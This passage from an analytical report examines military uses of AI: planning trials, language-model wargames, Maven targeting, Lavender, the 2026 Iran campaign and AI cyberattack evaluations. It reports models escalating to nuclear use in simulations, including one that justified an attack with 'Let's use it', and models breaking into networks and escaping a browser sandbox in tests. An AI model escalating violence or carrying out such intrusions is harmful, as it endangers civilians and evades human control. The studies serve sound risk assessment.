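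*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's account for the Air Force, reports the scores for DASH 3 and quotes Ohlund as saying that the machines were "up to 90% faster". That doesn't quite match the other figures, since cutting 90 percent from 19 minutes leaves nearly two minutes, so the numbers may come from different tools or problems. The Air Force organised the trial, entered one of the tools and judged the plans, and it wants the programme to succeed. Henley doesn't report whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine.

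She also doesn't say how many participants or plans there were. If the 48 percent came from just 25 human plans, 12 of them workable, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 67 percent, still far below 97. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but there are several other possible explanations.

The Air Force compared the best tool with typical human performance, and it didn't publish scores for the other tools or for the best human team. Ohlund also told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the tools all received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and the people forgot or misremembered some of the contents. The company with the winning tool had cleaned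 up every spreadsheet and reworked the written material so that its software could use them. The 19-to-1 comparison doesn't include the time this took. In a real war, somebody would have to do the same work whenever the data changed.

The result is good evidence that software can beat tired, inexperienced people at combining a lot of unfamiliar but reliable data. It is weaker evidence about an experienced staff working on a familiar problem with its own systems. The scores are also judgements of plans, not results of battles. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

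Errors may also depend on the tool and the task. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) in DASH 3, but the headline of TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* indicates that they were a problem in the earlier DASH 2 trial. Only 70 percent of one tool's recommendations in DASH 2 were valid, although the Air Force thought a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent.

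DASH 2 also showed that software can produce plans faster than anyone can read them. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Reading 6,000 plans at one minute each would take an officer 100 hours. In practice, the software would have to choose which few to show the officer, much as the staff in Aguirre's story decide what reaches their slow chief executive.

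A Space Force officer led a mixed crew in the July 2026 trial. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes runs with and without the companies' tools. This comparison is more useful than one between people and machines, because armed forces intend to use the two together. The Air Force says the tools free people to think about harder matters, but its account contains no measurements that would let an outsider check the claim.

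### Language models as national leaders

In the DASH trials, people had already set the operation's goal. Several research teams have instead run simulated crises in which language models decide whether to fight.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that developers have long since replaced. In each game, copies of one model led eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games for each model in each of three scenarios, 150 in total.

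No model significantly calmed things down, even in games that began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the peaceful scenario, nuclear attacks made up only 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions, but it took so many actions that this came to about 1.2 attacks per game. The share was 7 percent for a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, which justified one attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

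*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame. An American carrier group confronts Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and teams advise the president in two rounds with 21 possible actions. The researchers recruited 214 experts, who played in 48 teams. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate such teams, with 80 games for each setup.

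GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. By this measure, the more capable models imitated people less well. All three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of an AI weapon to pick targets. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another. Describing them all as strict pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

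In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models, though developers have since replaced these too. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

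In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table shows how far each model escalated in the 14 times it played a leader.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

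GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, so its figure for that outcome is misleading. Payne's rules gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more severe. At 10 percent, a leader who took ten such actions would have a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. Accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's moves into all-out war, one of which it had described as strictly limited to military targets. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, questions Payne's use of the accident rule.

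GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a time limit, and its median peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175 to 900. If deadlines made no difference, the chance that its six losses would include all four open-ended games would be about 3 percent. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, which may have caused the change.

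These games also provide some evidence on whether an AI would yield to threats. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opposing model reduced its level of escalation only 25 percent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. But the threats were against imaginary countries, not the models themselves, so the results are weak evidence of whether a government could coerce an AI by threatening to erase it.

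### Why the models escalated

Payne suspects that the models' training explains much of their behaviour, including GPT-5.2's restraint when there was no deadline. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point to the texts that models learn from. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model that learned from the public record would get a distorted picture.

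League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from the design of the games instead. They gave two nuclear-armed countries a border dispute and let the models describe their own moves rather than choose from a list. The countries avoided war, even after the researchers gave one of them extra nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each case only a few times, and they say their results cannot separate the two explanations.

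The rules of Payne's game support their suspicion. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game, so a player who wanted to win had little reason to make a concession. The models could see the results of earlier turns and could have learned that restraint lost territory. An older finding also supports the suspicion. When the American military replaced human players with computer models in early wargames, the games involved more nuclear use, even though those programs had not learned from books on strategy.

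But the rules can't explain why models behaved so differently under them. In Payne's alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini threatened strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Both the model and the game evidently matter. League and Dawson propose running a single model a few hundred times, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately. This would be an inexpensive way to find out how much the game contributes.

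Small changes to a prompt can also have surprising effects. When Lamparth and colleagues included the president's priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalating the crisis. Longer simulated discussions made the models' choices more aggressive too. A model may also be repeating history rather than responding to events in the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before.

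Running the same game thousands of times would measure a model's behaviour in that game more precisely, but it would not remove the model's bias. To learn how a model would behave in a crisis, an army would have to vary the goals, deadlines and wording, and it could still miss the combination that mattered.

### Playing a leader and advising one

Payne's models had to act in every turn, playing a leader whose personality he had written. One of the two leaders was unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, which may have encouraged some of the bluster. An adviser's job is different, because a president could ask an AI for the three best ways to end a crisis without war, question its assumptions, consult other people and ignore its answer. A model that launches missiles when playing an imaginary premier might still give sensible advice.

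The study by Lamparth and colleagues seems closer to a test of advice, since its teams made recommendations to a president. But the researchers asked the models to imitate what human teams would do, not to recommend the best course of action, so a model that imitated the teams poorly might still give good advice. A test of advice would have officials handle a simulated crisis with an AI to consult, then compare their decisions with those of officials who had no AI.

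Rivera and colleagues think AI is more likely to advise people than to make decisions itself, and that advising is probably safer because a person decides. But they warn that people facing too much information may come to approve an AI's recommendations with little thought. Their experiment had no human decision-makers, so it could not show how often this would happen.

### Whether officers notice mistakes

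The DASH results come from people working near such tools, but they don't settle this question either. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more as she used them. She described some of their output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Her trust is useful if she finds and fixes the remaining 20 percent, but Henley does not report how many faulty plans participants caught.

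Planning faster helps only if someone notices the plan's errors in time. The next table combines the shares of workable plans from the DASH trials with invented rates at which officers catch bad plans.

| Who makes 1,000 plans | Workable | Bad plans that officers catch | Bad plans that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 48% | 95% | 26 |
| Best tool in DASH 3 | 97% | 90% | 3 |
| Best tool in DASH 3 | 97% | 20% | 24 |
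| One tool in DASH 2 | 70% | 90% | 30 |
| One tool in DASH 2 | 70% | 20% | 240 |

If officers stopped checking plans carefully, those using the best tool would let through almost as many bad plans as a mediocre staff that checked its own work, but they would still produce many more good ones. With the weaker tool, the results would be disastrous, though officers might feel just as confident.

If an officer needs ten minutes to check a plan carefully, whether the tool or a person wrote it, the job takes 11 minutes with the tool and 29 without it. The tool then makes the job less than three times as fast, rather than 19 times, which is still a large gain in a battle. A commander who skipped the check to save time would be relying on the tool's error rate in battle being no higher than in the trial, and a clever enemy would try to create conditions that made it much higher.

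Catching errors may also get harder as the tools improve. An officer using a tool that is right 97 percent of the time sees a bad plan about once in 33, and could easily stop checking. A trial with only 20 plans would have a 54 percent chance of including no bad ones. To measure how much officers rely on the tool, the organisers would have to slip in plans with known faults, such as a tanker that arrives too late or a route over a missile battery, and count how many the officers approve.

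## What armed forces have gained from AI in logistics, targeting and planning

The Air Force's planning trials ended once judges had scored the plans, but in a war a good plan can still fail because the enemy has moved or the bombs have run out. A tool's effect on the fighting is therefore harder to measure than its output, such as the number of targets it processes or the hours it saves, and armed forces and their suppliers mostly publish figures on output.

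### Supply, transport and maintenance

Moving an army overseas is a scheduling problem. Planners have to decide what goes on which ship or aircraft, from which port and in what order, and one late ship can force changes to hundreds of other entries in the schedule. During the build-up to the 1991 Gulf War, American planners began using DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, to do this scheduling. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time, and produced in hours plans that had taken weeks. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that funded DART, said the tool had more than repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI.

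DARPA had an interest in saying so. DART also could not make ships sail faster. If a deployment took three weeks to plan and 12 weeks to carry out, cutting the planning to a day would shorten the whole operation by about a fifth. Such a tool probably helps more when something goes wrong and planners need a new schedule quickly, as when the *Antares*, one of the fast American cargo ships, broke down in the Atlantic in August 1990 with part of a division's equipment on board. But Iraq left the coalition alone for months while coalition forces gathered, so slower planning might have delayed the coalition's attack without changing who won.

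American commanders now use AI to manage stocks of munitions and spare parts and to match weapons to targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report on the 2026 war with Iran, relayed by Sky News Arabia in *مسؤول أميركي* ("American official"). Other software looks for signs that a part is about to fail, so that mechanics can replace it first. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the American services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance, although Pentagon policy had called for it since 2007, and did not consistently track its results. That record gives little reason to assume a gain as large as the 20 percent more aircraft in the earlier combat example.

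### What Chinese military writers want from AI

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has similar hopes for logistics. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), reviewed more than 100 articles from military-related Chinese journals and newspapers published between January 2024 and July 2025. Army, navy and air force units in several provinces reported using AI to manage warehouses and moving towards fully automatic ones. Researchers also proposed software to predict how much fuel aircraft will need, how long bearings will last and when lorries will reach a port.

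Some proposals are much further from use. One group at a PLA logistics university imagines humanoid robots that carry supplies into dangerous areas, repair equipment and print new parts on the battlefield. It admits that batteries, control of the robots' movements and unreliable algorithms are all obstacles. The group also calls the speed of logistics a critical bottleneck for the rapid, large-scale strikes the PLA wants to carry out. Yet the reviewers found far more studies of AI in weapons than in logistics, and they wonder whether supply will again lag behind weapons.

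Most of the writing is about the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. Two officers from an air defence brigade describe a system that works rather like a taxi app. It would publish a live list of targets, estimate the damage each available weapon would do, and assign the strikes itself, so commanders would not decide in advance which unit strikes what. Others write about swarms of cheap drones. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that one operator could control more than 200 drones in formation.

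PLA writers openly discuss the obstacles to using AI. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it lacks data from real combat, especially underwater and in complicated air battles. The writers worry that an enemy will feed their systems false signals, maps and videos, plant backdoors in the software, or attack the computing centres and power stations it relies on. They also doubt their own officers' abilities. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who struggle with tasks such as judging a situation or deploying forces, and such commanders would also find it hard to tell whether an AI's assessment is sound. Some writers fear that software will keep officers inside an "information cocoon", or make mistakes so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them.

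Wang and colleagues found little writing by PLA researchers about AI escaping human control or causing escalation. They can't tell whether the researchers are uninterested, discuss these subjects only in secret journals, or leave them to civilians. This scarcity is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese commanders believe, but it is consistent with how Chinese officials dismissed the subject at the 2024 talks in Switzerland.

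Journal articles are also an uncertain guide to what an army can do, and the reviewers could read only the abstracts of some of them. They found reports from several regions of AI in actual use for logistics, but only concepts for faster kill chains and cooperating machines. Public evidence of any gains the PLA has made from AI so far comes mainly from warehouses.

### Maven and the staff of 20

The American targeting system is much better documented. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones and satellites were collecting far more pictures than people could look at. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. The software company Palantir's Maven Smart System shows these pictures on one map, along with radar data, intercepted signals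 and documents. Software draws a yellow box around a possible target. A user can then compare the aircraft or guns within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result.

The best-known measure of Maven's value comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a CSET study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. With Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many people regard as the most efficient in American history.

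The corps achieved this result in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, where nobody was jamming its communications in earnest or shooting at its headquarters, so it does not mean that Maven can replace 99 percent of the people in a war. The two figures may also cover different kinds of work, since one is the number of people in a cell and the other is the number of staff who supported one. The 20 people also depended on engineers from at least 21 companies, who revised the software every 90 days. Probasco based her study on interviews with people who had built or used Maven, and outsiders cannot check how it performed in the exercises.

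A large saving is still plausible. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If those figures are exact, software that did all the collecting would let each analyst do about 33 times as much analysis. A hundredfold saving would also require the analysis to become three times as fast.

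In earlier tests, Maven was less accurate than the corps's own analysts. It identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, while they managed 84 percent. Its training pictures came largely from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. Soldiers in the exercises noticed that one algorithm got worse when the weather changed, and its developers quickly improved it. An army at war could fix such errors only if its soldiers noticed them and the engineers were still willing and able to help.

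### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI often does the simpler job of guiding a drone to a target that a pilot has chosen. Small attack drones usually depend on a radio link to the pilot, and jamming tends to break it during the last few hundred metres. With AI guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and software steers the drone into it even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that this raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

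At a 15 percent hit rate, a unit uses nearly seven drones for each hit. At 75 percent, it uses fewer than one and a half. These hit rates are estimates, not results from a controlled comparison, and a hit does not always destroy a vehicle. Wang and colleagues noted in March 2026 that pilots still fly most drones in the war by hand. If only one drone in ten had the guidance, the overall hit rate would rise from 15 to 21 percent.

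Russian units began flying drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which cannot be jammed, and Ukrainian units copied them. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, but it solves much the same problem as AI guidance. Russia also has AI-guided drones. Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian model called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using a processor designed by the American company Nvidia. Drones have made movement near the front very dangerous for both armies. The front moved slowly through 2025, so AI guidance seems to have helped each side hold its ground more than it helped either to win.

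### Target selection in Gaza

Israel had been using AI to recommend targets for years before the United States did so against Iran. Its Gospel system suggests buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded Israel's armed forces until 2023, said that people had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 in a day.

A second system, Lavender, rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), an article in +972 Magazine, and reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers told him that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. At that rate, a list of 37,000 names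 would contain about 3,700 mistakes.

The Israeli military denied that it used AI to decide who was a militant. It described its systems as databases that help analysts compare information, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal requirements. Both accounts could be partly true, because an army may require careful checks while some officers, under pressure to find more targets, don't carry them out. Outsiders don't have the logs they would need to tell how often this happened.

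The output was enormous by either account, but its effect on the war was much less clear. Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, said in January 2025 that Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. When a ceasefire began that October, after two years of war, Hamas still held part of Gaza. Its fighters could shelter in tunnels and change their phones, and the bombing may have brought it recruits. Israel's government could not use lists of targets to decide who should rule Gaza afterwards, the kind of decision that Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement.

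### The air war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the American total at more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The average after the first day was therefore about 320 a day. The pace may have dropped because planners had used up a list prepared before the war, or because they had fewer weapons to spare.

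CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven. According to *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, described the first day as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The two comparisons may use different measures. But if the 2003 assault was about half as large, a big enough staff could already run a very heavy bombing campaign without Maven, and the software's main contribution may have been to reduce the staff and time needed.

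Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who commands the US Air Force's special operations, credited AI with getting warnings of threats to the cockpit in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 375 kilometres in 25 minutes and less than one in three seconds, so the old warnings could arrive long after the aircraft had reached the danger. This claim is more useful than a count of targets because faster warnings could have kept crews alive, but it comes from the commander of the force that used the tool.

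Cooper said the United States had met its military objectives in less than 40 days. But within about a month, American intelligence agencies were telling policymakers that Iran retained much of its missile force. According to The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), classified assessments from early May found that Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and 70 percent of its pre-war missiles, and had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. People who knew the assessments described them to reporters. The White House rejected the findings and repeated that the Iranian military had been "crushed".

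The Americans already knew where many of these sites were. i24NEWS's *US intelligence assesses Iran retains 70% of prewar missile stockpile* adds that planners had too few bunker-busting bombs and needed to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea. They tried to seal the entrances of the hardened sites instead of destroying what was inside. The results were mixed, and Iran reopened most of the sites. A targeting system twice as fast would not have helped much, because the Americans were short of bombs.

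Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, reported for Reuters that the two sides had a preliminary peace deal by mid-June. American aircraft were bombing again in July. Zhang (2026), in *US's Own Reports Find Further Strikes on Iran Are Futile*, relayed a report that US intelligence expected further strikes to achieve nothing. By early September, Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) described new American assessments that Iran was set on continuing the war. Iranian leaders thought they now understood the limits of American pressure and the leverage the Strait of Hormuz gave them.

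The United States was far stronger than Iran before it adopted Maven, so the war is a poor test of whether AI can reverse a military balance. It does show how a weaker opponent adapts. Even without software to match the American system, Iran could dig out its tunnels, keep its launchers moving and threaten shipping. Israel used AI to study intercepted Iranian communications to plan the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Sky News Arabia, but Iran kept fighting after his death.

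### Language models in the operations of 2026

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, played a part in these operations, but much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. Central Command has confirmed that it used "a variety" of AI tools against Iran, but its spokesman refused to say which ones or which companies supplied them. People familiar with the operations told Manson that the tools included Maven, that Anthropic's Claude model was running on it, and that Claude had become central to the campaign.

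Some named people have come close to confirming this. In March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told reporters that his company's products were "integrated with Anthropic". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had relied on a single AI supplier for its classified systems. It is well established, then, that Claude was available inside Maven, and officers likely used it during the bombing. It is much less clear what they asked it to do. CSIS describes tools that answer questions about uploaded documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action, but its description is based partly on demonstrations and Palantir's own documents. An anonymous official estimated that language models make targeting five times as fast, but no published measurement supports that figure.

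The evidence about Venezuela is thinner. American forces captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas in January 2026. The next month, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. Reuters covered the claim in *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. Anthropic told Fox News, in a story carried by WRGA News, that it could not comment on any specific operation. The Journal's article, which appeared in To Vima, noted that such tools can do anything from summarising documents to controlling drones. If Claude summarised reports for the planners, the raid might have gone much the same way without it.

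### Who controls a supplier's model

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, barred two uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to lethal operations in general. When the two sides renegotiated the contract, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon argued that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use a tool they have bought.

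Accounts differ on how the Venezuela raid affected the quarrel. *The Cost of Conscience*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites an Axios report that Anthropic complained to Palantir about Claude's part in the raid. Anthropic said it had only discussed how its two limits applied.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes that the government had previously reserved this label for foreign adversaries. The bombing of Iran began the next day. The military kept using Claude in the campaign because it had built Claude deeply into its systems, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic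 in Pentagon AI fight*.

Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports her finding that the company had no back-door access to models already running in national security systems. She also noted that, days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force it to supply its technology. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered lawful and necessary. The Pentagon can therefore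 keep removing Claude and bar its contractors from using it in defence work.

The judges disagreed about the law and the government's motives, but their main technical points are compatible. Owning the computers gives a state only part of the control it would want over a weapon. A supplier that cannot reach into a classified network can still train a model to refuse certain requests before delivering it. It can also stop providing new versions, and an army with an old model may fall behind one with a new model.

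Anthropic also depended on the military, since it could not stop the military from using the copies it already had. The Pentagon has since agreed with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX to put their models on its classified networks, and Michael promised that it would never again rely on a single supplier. With several suppliers, a refusal by any one of them would be less serious. But connecting a new model to a classified system takes a lot of work, and a government could not count on finishing it in the middle of a war. The problem might be much worse with a superintelligence, because there might be only one supplier.

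### How speed moves decisions to software

Admiral Cooper said that AI lets American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", and that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot. How much that final decision means depends on how long those people have to make it. Probasco reports that army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike and which to dismiss. The table compares this goal with the Lavender officers' account and with the bombing of Iran. The calculations are based on 20 people being on duty at all times and each target needing only one of them, though the staffing for Iran is invented.

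| Case | Time a person can spend on each target |
|---|---|
| Lavender, as officers described it | about 20 seconds |
| Maven, at 1,000 decisions an hour | 72 seconds |
| First day against Iran, 1,000 targets | about 29 minutes |
| 38 days against Iran, 13,000 targets | about 84 minutes |

So a very large number of strikes does not prove that nobody checked them. A staff the size of the one in the exercises could have spent almost half an hour on each of the first day's targets. At 1,000 decisions an hour, the same staff could do little more than glance at the screen. The 20 seconds spent on each name in Gaza also reflect a choice. Checking 37,000 names at that speed takes one officer about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it would take 20 officers about 23 working weeks. If an army finds this too slow, shortening the check is easier than adding officers or shortening the list.

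More time does not help an officer who has the wrong information. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* reports that 175 people died, most of them schoolgirls and staff. It also cites a New York Times report that the preliminary inquiry blamed outdated intelligence. The school had been separate from the military base next door since 2016, but a database still listed it as a target. Investigators had not established whether AI contributed to the mistake. An officer would have approved the strike even after rereading the old record for 29 minutes, but might have noticed the sports fields within seconds of looking at a recent picture.

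If one target in 100 on a list is out of date, a campaign against 13,000 targets will hit 130 wrong places unless somebody catches the errors. Before Maven, analysts moved each detection by hand through eight or nine separate systems. This was slow, but several people saw each detection along the way and had some chance to notice a mistake. When one system does all of this, an army has to add such checks back deliberately, and each check takes up some of the time the system saved.

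Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Much of the deciding happens before the approval. Central Command's spokesman said AI did the first screening of incoming data in the Iran campaign, which left analysts free to verify and interpret what remained. If software reduces 10,000 possible targets to 1,000, people may examine all 1,000 and never see the other 9,000, including any launcher the software mistook for a lorry.

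Rivals also push each other to go faster. Wang and colleagues suggest that a rival could respond to a faster Chinese kill chain by speeding up its own, and PLA officers write about "instant kills" partly because they expect the United States to use AI against them. A rival could also use decoys and interference, which would make careful checking more valuable while leaving both armies less time for it.

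## What tests and attacks show about AI in cyber operations

Maven can speed up a bombing campaign, but aircraft still take time to reach their targets and an air force can run out of bombs. A cyberattack has fewer physical limits, because software can carry out most of it. Aschenbrenner was thinking of hacking when he suggested that a lead of only months in AI might decide a war. The evidence about current systems comes from tests on simulated networks and real software, and from cases where AI companies caught people using their models for cyberattacks.

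### The stages of an attack

An attacker usually starts with reconnaissance, which means learning what computers the target has and what software they run. The attacker then looks for a weakness, such as a flaw in a program, a careless setting or an employee who is easy to fool, and uses it to get into one machine. From there, the attacker collects passwords and moves through the network towards the computers that matter. The attacker can steal the data or shut the system down only after these steps, and the operation may fail if somebody notices it along the way.

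AI seems to help most with writing code and searching for weaknesses. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3 percent of these users had the AI write malicious software, but only 6.5 percent used it to help them move through a network they had broken into. The figures cover only people Anthropic caught, and more sophisticated attackers may choose models that nobody monitors.

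AI models have improved much less at avoiding detection than at breaking into systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on short exercises. Astra's average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100 percent, up from Sol's 85 percent. Its average at evasion was 52 percent, compared with Sol's 51 percent. An army that switched from Sol to Astra could expect to get into more networks, but not to stay hidden in them any better.

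### The 32-step simulated attack

AISI, the British government's testing body, built a simulated company network of about 20 computers for an exercise called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

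AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The earlier Mythos version had also finished in three of ten, but with so few attempts, the later version's improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would do at least this much better about 18 percent of the time. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. This is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

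The simulation is much easier than a real attack on a well-run network. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. If each of the 32 steps had a 2 percent chance of alerting a defender, an attacker who completed them all would have a 48 percent chance of raising at least one alert, or 81 percent if the chance were 5 percent a step. A real attacker can keep trying after a failure, but each attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside. It plans to add active defenders to future tests.

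AISI also tests particular skills with a set of shorter tasks. Using the same kind of measure as METR, it estimated in February 2026 that the length of task the best models could complete 80 percent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. AISI can't say by how much, because Mythos Preview solved even the six longest tasks every time.

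In more recent tests by Irregular, Astra succeeded 59 percent of the time on average, compared with 27 percent for Sol, on longer exercises that require a complete attack, including recovery from setbacks. Irregular also set 226 challenges on real software and hardware without planting any flaws for the models to find. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the few challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place.

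### What OpenAI means by Critical

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability, which requires its strictest safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new plan of attack against a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

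OpenAI's experts tested Astra by asking it to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They supplied the source code and ordinary research tools but gave no advice, and Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it broke out of the browser's protective sandbox, but OpenAI then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

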